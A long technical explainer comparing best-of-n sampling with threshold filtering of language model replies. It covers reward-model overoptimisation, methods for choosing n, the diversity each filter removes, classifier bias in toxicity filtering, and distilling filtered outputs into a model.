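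Ordinary random error in the score can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is then a gain in the gold score, so selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the expected gold score. For the gold score to fall, the errors must be unusually large or systematic among the highest-scoring replies, as in the example of the invented source.

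A developer can't take the best n from this study, because the curve depends on the values of α and β for the particular reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect. The gold model was also only a substitute for human judgement. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the preference labels were noise, about the rate at which human annotators disagree, and performance fell once n exceeded 16.

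### Choosing n by true quality

In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, storing 512 replies to each problem. They scored the replies with two small reward models, OASST and Skywork, and measured true quality by comparing the replies with the known answer. With OASST, the average score of the selected replies kept rising with n, while accuracy peaked and then fell. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from one draw to best-of-256.

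| Base model | OASST score | Skywork score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

For Qwen with OASST, the best n was 1, so any amount of selection did harm. Skywork improved all three models even at n = 256. A developer therefore can't set a safe n from the base model or the task alone. Nor can they detect the harm from the score, because it rises in both cases.

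If the developer knows the true quality of every stored reply, finding the best n is easy. They can simulate best-of-n on the stored replies and plot true quality against n. Usually they have much less, perhaps one rated reply per prompt from a product's logs. The method of Schweisthal and colleagues works with such data:

1. For each logged prompt, draw a pool of further replies from the base model and score them.
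2. Use the pool to estimate the quantile rank u of the rated reply.
3. For each candidate n, weight the rated reply's true quality by n·u^(n−1), the probability ratio under best-of-n.
4. Average the weighted qualities over all prompts to estimate the true quality of best-of-n.

At n = 16, a reply at the 99th percentile has a weight of 13.8, and one at the median has a weight of 0.0005. Best-of-n selection needs no token probabilities, so it also works with models whose interface returns only text. If the base model repeats replies, the formula for the weight is slightly different.

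The estimate is noisy because a few replies carry most of the weight. Schweisthal and colleagues reduce the noise with a second model that predicts true quality. They average its predictions for the replies that best-of-n would select from the pool, then add the weighted difference between actual and predicted quality for the rated reply. This removes the bias that poor predictions would introduce, but it can't add information about rare replies. At n = 256, their 3,973 rated replies were equivalent to only about 25 equally weighted ones.

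One proposed rule for choosing n, *Value Maximization*, selects the n with the highest estimated quality. Another, *Safe Improvement*, computes a lower confidence bound on each candidate n's improvement over a single draw, adjusting for the number of candidates compared. It selects the n with the highest bound, or n = 1 if no bound is above zero. With enough data, the chance that this n lowers average quality should be at most 5%.

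On Qwen with the OASST score, Value Maximization chose a harmful n in 73% of trials and lost 0.82 points of accuracy on average. Safe Improvement reduced these figures to 14% and 0.19 points. The 14% is still well above the 5% target because the confidence intervals were too narrow at large n. Safe Improvement's caution also reduces the gain when the score is good. On Gemma with Skywork, Safe Improvement gained 20.6 points, while using n = 256 gained 23.7. Both rules choose one n for all prompts, so even a correct choice can make the replies to some prompts worse.

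### Is best-of-n optimal?

Two theoretical papers, both co-authored by Adam Block, reach different answers. They differ in how they measure success and how they measure the score's error.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure success by the average true reward. The score's error, ε, is the root-mean-square difference between score and true reward over replies from the base model. The loss is how far the average true reward falls below that of some better distribution of replies, called the comparator. C is the ratio of a reply's probability under the comparator to its probability under the base model, averaged over the comparator's replies. A large C means that the comparator relies on replies that the base model rarely gives.

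Huang and colleagues prove that any method that samples and scores replies will, in some cases, lose at least ε√C/4, however many draws it makes. The factor ε√C comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that for any distribution with average ratio C, the average score exceeds the average true reward by at most ε√C.

The same inequality applies to the filters. C is 1/p for a threshold filter and n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, for best-of-n. On a reward scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.05, the score can overstate the true reward by at most 0.07 for a top-half threshold and 0.14 for best-of-16. For best-of-1,000, the limit is 1.12, which provides no guarantee because it is larger than the scale.

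Best-of-n has trouble with comparators whose ratio is sometimes very high. It can't raise any reply's ratio above n, and up to C/n of the comparator's output may lie beyond that limit. Increasing n reduces this share but lets the score overstate the true reward by more. With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the allowances for these two effects add up to at least 0.18, reached at about n = 270, compared with 0.04 for ε√C. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n falls short of the best achievable guarantee in this setting, even when n is tuned. It reaches that guarantee under the stronger condition that the comparator's ratio has a fixed maximum.

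Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, penalises the *chi-squared divergence* from the base model, which equals C − 1. Maximising the average score minus β/2 times this divergence gives each reply a probability ratio of

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Replies scoring below λ are excluded, and above λ the ratio rises in a straight line. If scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and β = 0.02, then λ is 0.8 and the maximum ratio is 10. A 0.1% fault at the top then comes out about 1% of the time. Huang and colleagues sample from this distribution with a form of rejection sampling, and they prove that extra draws don't make the result worse. On GSM8K with an OASST reward model, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell with n, while that of their method did not fall.

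Sriraman and Block measure success by the true win rate against the base model. They measure error by how often ranking two base-model replies by score gives a different result from ranking them by true quality. A tie in only one of the two rankings counts as half an error. They point out that a true numerical reward may not exist when people only compare replies. Squared error also changes if every score doubles, although best-of-n still selects the same replies.

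In the earlier example, the score ranks a pair wrongly whenever exactly one of the two replies is faulty, so the pairwise error is about 0.2%. Best-of-n makes no reply more than n times as likely, so the score can overstate the win rate by at most n times the pairwise error. For best-of-64 that limit is 12.8 percentage points, and the actual overstatement is about 6 points.

Sriraman and Block's bound on the total loss has one term for this overstatement, which grows with n, and one for the part of the comparator's output that best-of-n cannot reach, which shrinks with n. They prove that, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, no method that samples and scores replies can guarantee a smaller loss than best-of-n with the right n. The proof assumes that every individual reply has probability zero, which is only approximately true of a language model.

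The two results are consistent. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is worth 1,000 points and the rest are worth between 0 and 1. Finding it 1% of the time adds about 10 points to the average reward but at most one percentage point to the win rate. The hard cases that Huang and colleagues construct depend on rare, valuable replies like this one, and Sriraman and Block note that such replies barely affect the win rate.

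When a reply is simply right or wrong, average reward and win rate measure essentially the same thing, and both papers find best-of-n optimal if n is well chosen. Their disagreement therefore matters mainly for open-ended tasks such as dialogue, and the experiments don't settle it. Sriraman and Block say that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly gave better results or needed fewer samples than the chi-squared method, but Huang and colleagues report several cases in which the chi-squared method reached a higher true reward.

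For open-ended quality, where people can only say which reply they prefer, the win rate seems the better measure. It measures safety poorly, because a dangerous reply and a slightly dull one each count as a single loss. The average cost and the maximum probability ratio are more suitable for a developer worried about rare, severe harm.

### Choosing at random among the top scorers

Even when the goal is win rate, best-of-n gets worse if n is too large. Sriraman and Block propose a variant without this problem. They penalise only the part of a reply's probability that exceeds M times its base probability, and set the penalty rate at the highest possible score. Raising a reply's probability above that limit then never improves the objective, because no reply's score exceeds the penalty rate. The best distribution gives the top-scoring replies M times their base probability, working down from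 the highest score until the probabilities add up to 1. This is the base model conditioned on the top 1/M of scores, which is the same as a threshold filter with p = 1/M.

A developer can sample approximately from the top 1/M of replies by score by drawing N replies and returning one at random from the N/M with the highest scores, rounding N/M up. With N = 64 and M = 16, the method picks among the top four. Unlike a threshold filter with a quantile threshold, it needs no pilot draws, because each batch provides its own estimate of the cut-off. If N is no larger than M, only the top reply qualifies and the method is ordinary best-of-N.

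If the method picks from the top k replies, each of the N draws has at most a 1/k chance of being returned, so no reply can become more than N/k times as likely. As N grows, k grows with it so that N/k never exceeds M. With M = 16, the method returns the fault that occurs in 0.1% of draws about 1.6% of the time, whether N is 64 or 1,024, while best-of-1,024 returns it 64% of the time.

The bound on the lost win rate multiplies the pairwise error by M instead of N. Only the 1/N term depends on N, and it comes from estimating the cut-off from a finite batch. If a different model provides the opposing replies, this term becomes √(M/N), and the other terms grow with how much more likely any reply is under that model than under the base model.

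M still needs tuning, because it now controls how strongly the filter selects on the score. A small M excludes few mediocre replies, while a large M amplifies the score's errors. In the example where 0.1% of the base model's replies have the fault, the best M is about 22. If 1% had it, the best M would be about 7. A developer could estimate the true quality at each M from logged ratings, as Schweisthal and colleagues do for n. Each rated reply would get a weight of M if it is in the top 1/M and zero otherwise.

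Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the dominant method where performance doesn't have to hold up as N grows. Their variant performs about as well as tuned best-of-n and also has a parameter to tune, so the extra draws mainly protect against choosing N too large. Measured by the score itself, picking among the top 4 of 64 has a win rate of 96.2%, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16, but it requires four times as many draws. They also warn that their variant may be too conservative in practice.

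### Other regularised versions

Soft Best-of-n also limits how much extra draws can amplify a fault, as long as the scores have a maximum and the temperature λ stays fixed. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the largest factor by which selection can multiply an output's probability approaches 10 as n increases.

Other methods change the quantity that best-of-n maximises, such as one analysed by Ichihara and colleagues that adds β times a reply's log-probability under the base model to the reply's score. Suppose one candidate scores 5.0 with a log-probability of −120 and another scores 4.5 with −80. At β = 0.02, their totals are 2.6 and 2.9, so the method selects the second. The penalty depends on the probability of the exact wording, which is low for long replies even when their content is ordinary. A short faulty reply may therefore lose less than a long good one.

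A second version penalises a candidate's average distance in meaning from the rest of the batch. It measures distance by comparing *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. The penalty helps against an odd reply that appears once in 64 draws, but gives little protection against a fault that appears in most of them. Ichihara and colleagues also propose a simpler version that uses reply length, and in their experiments it did as well as the more complex ones or better.

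The benefit of regularisation can be understood as protection against a worst case. For a randomised version of the log-probability method, maximising the regularised objective is the same as maximising the average reward after an adversary has lowered some scores. The adversary may subtract an amount Δ from each reply's score, as long as the base model's average of exp(Δ/β) is at most 1. For a fault that the base model produces 0.1% of the time, this limits Δ to β·ln 1,000, or about 6.9β. If the reward model overrates the fault by more than that, the worst-case guarantee doesn't cover it.

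## How much diversity each filter removes

Both filters make the replies to a prompt less varied. Whether this is helpful or harmful depends on the quality of the replies removed. The loss of variety matters most when a model answers the same request many times, as when generating stories or training data, and least when a user wants one correct answer to an arithmetic problem.

*Entropy* measures this variety. It is the average of −ln(probability) over the replies that a model or filter returns. The exponential of the entropy is the *effective number* of replies, the number of equally likely replies that would have the same entropy. Ten equally likely replies have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and an effective number of 10. If one reply had a probability of 90% and the other nine shared the rest equally, the effective number would be only 1.7, although all ten could still appear.

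For the ten-reply example, the results are:

| | Effective replies | Effective acceptable replies | Chance that two users get the same reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | 8 | 10% |
| Threshold filter | 8 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Best-of-4 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 22.6% |

The threshold filter removes only the two unacceptable replies. Best-of-4 also reduces the effective number of acceptable replies by about a third.

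### Entropy and KL divergence

The entropy of a filter's output depends on its KL divergence from the base model and on how probable the returned replies were before filtering. For a filter with output distribution q, ln q(y) equals ln(q(y)/base(y)) + ln base(y). Averaging over the filtered replies and reversing the sign gives

entropy(q) = average of −ln base(y) over filtered replies − KL(q, base)

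If the score is independent of a reply's base probability, filtered replies have the same average negative log probability under the base model as unfiltered ones, and that average is the base model's entropy. Either filter then lowers entropy by exactly the KL divergence of its output distribution from the base model's. The threshold filter multiplies the effective number of replies by its acceptance rate p. Best-of-n multiplies it by e^((n−1)/n)/n, which is about 2.72/n when n is large.

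When the score and the base probability are related, two filters with the same KL divergence can change entropy very differently. Suppose a model gives one stock answer half the time and each of 50 other answers 1% of the time, so the effective number of answers is 14. Rejecting only the stock answer raises the effective number to 50, while accepting only the stock answer reduces it to 1. Both filters have a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

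A reward model that favours long, detailed replies probably works a little like a filter that favours low-probability outputs, because long replies tend to have low probabilities. A classifier that rates bland, common phrases highest works more like a filter that favours high-probability outputs.

### Where the loss falls

If the score is unrelated to base probability, both filters remove the same amount of entropy at equal KL divergence. For example, best-of-16 and a threshold that accepts the top 16% of replies by score each leave 16% of the effective number of replies. The threshold filter preserves all the variety inside the top 16% and none outside it. Best-of-16 draws 94% of its output from the same top 16% but favours the highest scores within that group, so the effective number of replies there is about 79% of what the threshold filter preserves.

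A threshold filter therefore removes more variety than best-of-n if its acceptance rate is below e^((n−1)/n)/n, which is 16% for n = 16. The next table gives the share of the effective number that remains when the two filters match on draws or win rate instead.

| n | Best-of-n | Threshold, same average draws | Threshold, same win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 25% | 40% |
| 16 | 16% | 6.3% | 12% |
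| 64 | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.1% |

A developer who uses a threshold filter to match the win rate of best-of-n with less compute gets less varied outputs. In the ten-reply example, a threshold filter that accepts only ranks 6 to 10 leaves five effective replies, compared with 5.3 for best-of-4, and completely excludes the acceptable replies at ranks 3, 4 and 5.

On the earlier gardening question, the threshold filter with a fixed safety threshold preserves 98% of the effective number, while best-of-16 on the classifier's raw rating preserves 16%. On the abusive prompt, the threshold filter preserves only 5%, but most of what it removes is the toxic text the developer wanted to remove.

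### Replies that become rare or impossible

The KL divergence used so far averages over the replies a filter returns, so it gives little weight to replies the filter almost eliminates. The KL divergence in the opposite direction, from base to filtered, averages ln(base(y)/filtered(y)) over the base model's replies. It is large when a filter makes ordinary base-model replies very rare.

For best-of-n without ties, the ratio inside the logarithm is 1/(n·u^(n−1)). The average of ln u over the base model's replies is −1, so

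KL(base, best-of-n) = n − 1 − ln n

Mroueh lists this expression as an upper bound and calls it the forward KL, though other authors use that term for the opposite direction. The expression equals 1.6 nats for best-of-4, 12.2 for best-of-16 and 58.8 for best-of-64. The usual KL divergence for best-of-64 is only 3.2 nats. Most of the difference comes from low-scoring replies. A reply at the 10th percentile of scores is about 6 × 10^13 times less likely under best-of-16 than under the base model.

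A strict threshold filter has an infinite divergence in this direction because it gives some of the base model's replies zero probability. The divergence is infinite whether the filter removes one reply in a million or nine-tenths of them, and whether those replies are poisonous recipes or good poems, so an infinite value shows only that the filter has made some replies impossible.

Letting a failing reply through with a tiny probability ε makes the divergence finite:

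ln(p + (1 − p)·ε) + (1 − p)·ln(1/ε)

For the gardening question, with p = 98%, this is 0.35 nats if ε is one in 100 million and 0.16 nats if ε is one in 10,000. No user would notice the difference between these two filters, so the number depends as much on the choice of ε as on lost variety.

### DeepMind's toxicity experiment

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind applied this kind of measure to both filters, using the same classifier for each. Their base model was trained on web text. For the classifier, they trained BERT, an earlier language model, on online comments that people had rated for toxicity, and it reached 96.8% accuracy on held-out comments.

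The first test measured how well the filter described earlier, capped at four draws, reduced toxicity. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 openings from English web pages. For each prompt, the system produced 25 continuations of 20 tokens. Perspective API, a commercial classifier separate from the filter, rated them. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations had a Perspective score above 0.5.

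| Prompt | Without the filter | With the capped filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 1% |
| Non-toxic | 44% | 5% |
| Toxic | 87% | 31% |

Human raters also found the filtered text less toxic. They rated it about the same as unfiltered text for grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt, so a reader who saw only one continuation at a time would have found little wrong with it.

To look for lost coverage, Welbl and colleagues measured *loss per token*, the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens of a human-written text. If a filter makes a kind of text less likely, the loss on that text rises. The increase is calculated like the per-token KL divergence from the base model to the filtered one, but on texts written by people instead of sampled from the base model. The researchers calculated separate upper bounds on the increase for Wikipedia sentences about male actors, female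 actors and each of four American ethnic groups.

| Filter | Lowest bound for any group | Highest bound for any group |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Threshold on toxicity, 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Threshold on toxicity, 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Threshold on toxicity, 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

These bounds apply to ordinary best-of-4 and to uncapped threshold filters that accept a failing text with probability one in 100 million. The capped filter from the toxicity test is weaker than best-of-4, so its loss would rise by less.

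Best-of-4 falls between a mild threshold and a strict one, which fits the theory. But we can't tell from these numbers which filter preserves more variety, because the bounds in the threshold rows depend on ε. If ε were one in 10,000, those bounds would all be half as large.

The bounds are also loose because Welbl and colleagues left out a rescaling step to make the calculation easier. After a filter reduces the probability of some texts, it must rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1, which makes every text more likely. For best-of-4 without ties, rescaling multiplies every probability by 4, which lowers the loss by ln 4, or 1.39 nats per text. For a 25-token sentence, that is 0.055 nats per token, about half of the reported increase. For a threshold filter, rescaling lowers the loss by about ln(1/p) per text.

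#### Why a small increase can hide a large removal

A threshold filter that lets failing texts through with probability ε raises the loss on a text by at most ln(1/ε), or 18.4 nats when ε is one in 100 million. This limit holds however biased the classifier is. It applies to the whole text, so it looks small when divided by the number of tokens.

If a classifier flagged every text that mentioned a female actor, such texts would almost never appear in the filtered output. Yet the loss on a 500-token article about a female actor would rise by at most 0.037 per token, compared with the base model's ordinary loss of 2.40 on web text. Welbl and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that a large increase in loss can reveal bias, but a small one doesn't rule it out.

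The bounds are more informative when converted back into rejection rates. In the calculation behind them, an accepted sentence adds nothing and a rejected one adds 18.4 nats. If the sentences averaged 25 tokens, an increase of 0.05 would mean the filter rejected about 7% of them, and an increase of 0.30 about 41%. Sentences about actors' careers in Wikipedia are presumably almost all harmless, so a threshold of 0.01 would discard a lot of benign text.

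The differences between groups also look larger in this form. At a threshold of 0.05, the bound is 0.05 for text about African Americans and 0.02 for text about Asian Americans. If the sentences were of equal length, the filter would reject those about African Americans about two and a half times as often. The missing rescaling affects every sentence equally, so it can't explain this gap, but differences in sentence length or rounding could account for part of it.

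The paper's clearest evidence of harm to marginalised groups comes from filtering training data instead of outputs. When Welbl and colleagues removed toxic documents and trained new models, the loss rose more for text about women than about men, and more for tweets in African-American English than in white-aligned English. For output filters, they provide only the loose bounds above on the equivalent effect.

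### Biased removal of benign text

An output filter inherits its classifier's biases. In the DeepMind study, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the base model's continuations, but in 4.1% of those that Perspective API scored above 0.5. One of the researchers read 50 such continuations and judged about a third toxic, a third harmless and a third unclear. Perspective API also scored 27.9% of tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in white-aligned English.

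Automatic scoring also overstated the difference between the model's continuations of prompts in the two dialects. At least one continuation scored above 0.5 for 72% of prompts in African-American English and 59% of prompts in the other dialect, while human raters gave the two sets of continuations average toxicity scores of 0.11 and 0.10.

The two filters respond differently to a biased classifier. Suppose 10% of the replies to a prompt mention a minority group, every reply is harmless, and the classifier gives replies that mention the group a toxicity score of 0.03 and the others 0.01. A threshold of 0.05 accepts every reply, so the share that mentions the group stays at 10%. Best-of-4 returns a reply that mentions the group only if all four draws do, which happens 0.01% of the time. A threshold of 0.02 would reject every reply that mentions the group.

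Real classifiers separate texts less cleanly. If the replies that mention the group were spread evenly over the lower-rated half of all replies, a threshold that rejects the bottom 2% would reduce their share from 10% to 9.8%, while best-of-4 would reduce it to 1.25%. A bias that only shifts ratings on the accepted side of the threshold doesn't change what a threshold filter accepts, but any bias in the ranking affects best-of-n, and the effect grows with n.

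This can happen on subjects unrelated to safety. If a reward model always prefers bulleted lists and the base model writes one in 20% of its responses to a prompt, best-of-16 returns a list 97% of the time.

### Wordings and meanings

Entropy counts two replies as different even if they differ only by a comma. If the base model has an average entropy of 0.5 nats per token, a 200-token reply has an entropy of 100 nats, which corresponds to an effective number of about 10^43 wordings. Best-of-16 reduces that number by 84%, which still leaves more than 10^42. Users care more about how many different ideas, answers or viewpoints remain.

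The same formulas work for meanings once replies with the same meaning are grouped. Suppose a request for a gift idea has five possible suggestions, each with a probability of 20% and thousands of wordings. If the reward model always ranks the suggestions in the same order, best-of-16 returns the top-ranked one 97% of the time and leaves 1.1 effective suggestions. If the scores depend only on the writing, all five suggestions remain equally likely. The KL divergence over wordings is 1.84 nats in both cases, so a developer can't predict from n alone how many ideas will remain.

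A threshold filter's acceptance rate also doesn't determine how much diversity it removes. A filter that accepts half of all replies might keep every suggestion and remove only the badly written versions, or it might remove two suggestions entirely.

### What researchers have measured

The numbers above follow from the formulas and their assumptions, and nobody seems to have checked them with a matched comparison on a current model. A search in October 2026 found no study of a model released in 2025 or 2026 that set both filters to the same KL divergence, quality or compute and then measured the variety of replies to each prompt.

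Older work on best-of-n mostly measured how much outputs vary across prompts, rather than among outputs for the same prompt. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared supervised training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and best-of-16 on summaries of Reddit posts by a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. They measured variety on each prompt only for the two training methods, by drawing 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. For best-of-16, they took one summary per post and measured how much the summaries of different posts varied. These summaries were about as varied as the supervised model's, or more so, in both word sequences and meaning.

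That result doesn't show that best-of-n preserves variety on each prompt, since different posts lead to different summaries. The same paper's results for a second family of models, OPT, show how much this measure can miss. The table gives the average distance in meaning between outputs of the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model.

| | Same post | Different posts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 0.45 | 0.73 |
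| Reinforcement learning | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Best-of-64 | not measured | 0.71 |

Reinforcement learning removed most of the variety among outputs for each post without changing the average across posts, so a similar loss under best-of-64 could have gone unnoticed.

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar measurement for best-of-2 on watermarked outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model. The ratio of distinct words to total words rose from 0.100 to 0.103 with one watermark and from 0.103 to 0.106 with another. The paper argues that variety across a whole dataset is what users experience. That is reasonable for someone who asks many different questions, but not for someone who asks for ten story ideas or for a class of students who all submit the same prompt. Best-of-2 is also a weak test, since by the formula it leaves 82% of the effective number of replies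 to each prompt.

*Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, cited earlier for its combined filter, compares a pass/fail rule with best-of-n on the same candidates. The pass/fail rule rarely rejected a reasoning trace and barely changed the training data. Choosing the best of five raised the traces' average usefulness for prediction by 0.43 to 0.56 over a random choice, depending on the dataset. This fits the expectation that a mild threshold changes little and a ranking changes a lot, but the comparison covers usefulness and not diversity.

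How much variety a filter can remove also depends on the model it is applied to. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions, with ten answers to each. The answers fell into an average of 9.3 distinct groups for the pretrained version and 3.6 for the version trained to follow instructions. On 28.5% of the questions, all ten answers from the second version fell into one group, so a filter would have little variety left to remove.

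### Testing a filter

A developer can compare the filters on their own prompts with one set of stored replies:

1. Choose prompts like those the filter will handle. Include some with one correct answer, some open-ended ones, and some where replies are likely to mention particular groups of people or use different dialects.
2. Draw several hundred replies to each prompt at the deployment settings and score them all.
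3. Calculate how often each filter would return each stored reply. A threshold filter gives equal weight to every reply that passes. For best-of-n, the reply ranked k from the bottom of N gets a weight of (k/N)^n − ((k−1)/N)^n, as in the ten-reply example.
4. Match the filters before comparing them. With 512 replies, best-of-16 has about the same KL divergence as accepting the 82 highest-scoring replies. A second comparison at equal true quality is often more useful.
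5. Group the replies by meaning, add up the weights in each group, and calculate the effective number of groups for each prompt. Average over prompts only at the end.

Calculating the weights from stored replies avoids running best-of-n repeatedly. Collecting 50 separate outputs from best-of-16 would take 800 draws per prompt. The stored set must be large, though, because best-of-64 puts most of its weight on a few replies. With 512 stored replies, the effective number of replies under best-of-64 is about 21, which is too few to find rare meanings, so the developer should store about 2,000. A test that uses actual filter outputs should take the same number from each filter, since more samples nearly always reveal more groups.

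#### Deciding which replies differ

For mathematics and other tasks with a definite result, replies can be grouped by their final answers, as in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025). For open-ended tasks, a person or a language model has to decide whether two replies differ in a way that matters. They might count two poems on the same subject as different, but not two explanations of the same theorem.

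Counting words takes less computation than comparing meanings, but the results can be misleading. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) drew 50 replies per prompt and found that a simple measure of repeated words correlated at 0.71 to 0.78 with similarity in meaning. Measures based on exact phrases correlated less strongly. *The Alignment Tax* grouped answers by shared word pairs, so it may have counted some paraphrases as different answers.

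The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counted replies that differed in ways that mattered for the task. After preference training of Llama 3.1 8B, this count didn't collapse and sometimes rose, although earlier work had found that token entropy fell.

#### Length and style

Most diversity measures depend on length, so length should be measured separately. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity on instruction-following tasks, and suspected that their measures didn't suit long outputs. Reward models often give longer replies higher scores, so best-of-n can change both length and diversity. Comparing replies of similar length helps to separate the two effects.

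The developer should also record how often each filter's outputs contain lists, stock openings, refusals or particular dialects. These rates can change sharply while the number of distinct meanings stays the same.

#### Acceptable replies on their own

An overall fall in diversity includes both the removal of bad replies and a narrower range of good ones. To separate the two effects, the developer needs to judge quality without using the filter's own score. They can then repeat the diversity calculation on only the acceptable replies, with the weights rescaled to add up to 1.

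Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, made this separation for training stages of the Olmo 3 models, using 16 outputs per prompt. They measured the average distance in meaning among all outputs, then among the correct ones. On IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the fall in diversity remained when they counted only correct outputs. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% remained, so nearly all the lost variety was in wrong answers.

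## Training a model to reproduce the filter

Best-of-16 generates 16 replies to every request and discards 15. *Distillation* moves this work into training. The developer runs the filter on a set of prompts, then trains a model so that a single draw from it resembles a filtered reply. With 20,000 prompts and 16 draws for each, generating the training data takes 320,000 draws. The distilled model needs 15 fewer draws per request, so it makes up for those draws after about 21,000 requests, not counting the computation for training. It also responds as fast as the base model and doesn't need a reward model to serve requests.

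A threshold filter with no cap on attempts never returns a failing reply, and best-of-n never makes a reply more than n times as likely as it was under the original model. A model trained to reproduce either filter only approximates its output distribution, so it can break these guarantees.

### Fine-tuning on filtered replies

The simplest recipe differs between the two filters only in its third step:

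1. Choose prompts like those the model will handle.
2. Draw several replies to each prompt from the base model and score them.
3. For a threshold filter, keep every reply that passes. For best-of-n, keep the highest-scoring reply from each batch of n.
4. Fine-tune the base model on the kept replies, using the same loss as in instruction tuning.

As a control for this recipe, Lambert suggests fine-tuning a second model on the same number of randomly chosen replies. If the filtered data give no better results than the random data, either the reward model or the replies provide no useful signal.

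Keeping every passing reply gives easy prompts more influence on training. With 16 draws per prompt, a prompt with a 98% acceptance rate supplies almost 16 examples on average. A prompt with a 5% rate supplies 0.8 on average, and none 44% of the time. Dividing each example's weight by the number of accepted replies to its prompt gives prompts equal influence, except for those with no accepted replies.

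The loss in step 4 is the average of −ln(model(y)) over the kept replies, where model(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to reply y. With unlimited data, this average equals

entropy(filtered) + KL(filtered, model)

The loss is the entropy of the filtered distribution plus KL(filtered, model). Training can't change the entropy, so minimising the loss minimises the KL divergence, and the ideal result is the filtered distribution itself. Kruszewski and colleagues show this for the threshold filter, and *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows it for best-of-n.

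These papers call KL(filtered, model) the *forward* KL and KL(model, filtered) the *reverse* or *backward* KL. The forward KL averages over the filter's replies, so it is large when the model rarely gives a reply that the filter often returns. The reverse KL averages over the model's replies, so it is large when the model gives replies that the filter would almost never return. In the ten-reply example, the threshold filter returns ranks 3 to 10 equally often. The next table shows both divergences for three imperfect copies of that filter.

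| Distilled model | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Returns ranks 1 and 2 in 5% of draws, otherwise correct | 0.05 | infinite |
| Returns rank 3 in 0.1% of draws, the other acceptable ranks equally often | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Always returns rank 10 | infinite | 2.08 |

Fine-tuning on filtered replies therefore puts more pressure on the model to cover all the acceptable replies than to avoid the unacceptable ones.

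With finite data, the loss penalises the model only for giving low probability to replies in the training set. If 1% of the accepted replies to a prompt take an unusual approach, a set of 16 accepted replies will include none of them 85% of the time, and the model can then miss that approach without penalty. Repeated passes over a small set can also make the model memorise it.

The model's own abilities also limit how well it can reproduce the filter. In the earlier example with openings A and B, the distilled model must start with A in only one reply out of ten, because few continuations of A are acceptable. Fine-tuning on finished replies can teach the model to do this, without the trial continuations that an exact segment filter needs.

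To reproduce the filter, the trained model has to distinguish openings of a reply that are likely to lead to a pass from those that aren't. If the base model solves a mathematics problem in 5% of draws, the trained model has to solve it every time, and a few correct solutions may not be enough to teach it that. If it can't distinguish good openings from bad ones, minimising the forward KL leads it to give probability to both, so it keeps much of the filter's variety but still produces many replies that the filter would reject.

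### Learning from winners and losers

Fine-tuning on best-of-n winners, which generates n replies to each prompt but trains on only one, has given weak results. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* reports only a marginal improvement over the base model. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) found that the method couldn't combine a high reward with a low KL divergence.

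BoNBoN training also uses the lowest-scoring reply in each batch. Under best-of-n, the logarithm of the probability ratio for a reply with quantile rank u is ln n + (n − 1)·ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n for the highest of n draws and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the lowest. So the winner's log-ratio exceeds the loser's by an average of

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

For n = 8, the constant is 18.15 nats. A loss on pairs takes the difference between the trained model's log-ratios for the winner and the loser, subtracts the constant, and squares the result. IPO, an existing method for training on preference pairs, uses a loss of the same form, but the developer has to tune the constant.

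Best-of-n does not exactly minimise this loss, although the paper presents it as the minimiser. Its average difference is correct, but the differences vary from pair to pair, and the squared loss penalises that variation. For n = 2, the minimiser over all reweightings is an exponential tilt, which multiplies base probabilities by e^(2u) and rescales. The error is small in this case, since the tilt wins 65.7% of comparisons with the base model at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, while best-of-2 wins 66.7% at 0.19 nats. The tilt has the highest possible win rate for its KL divergence.

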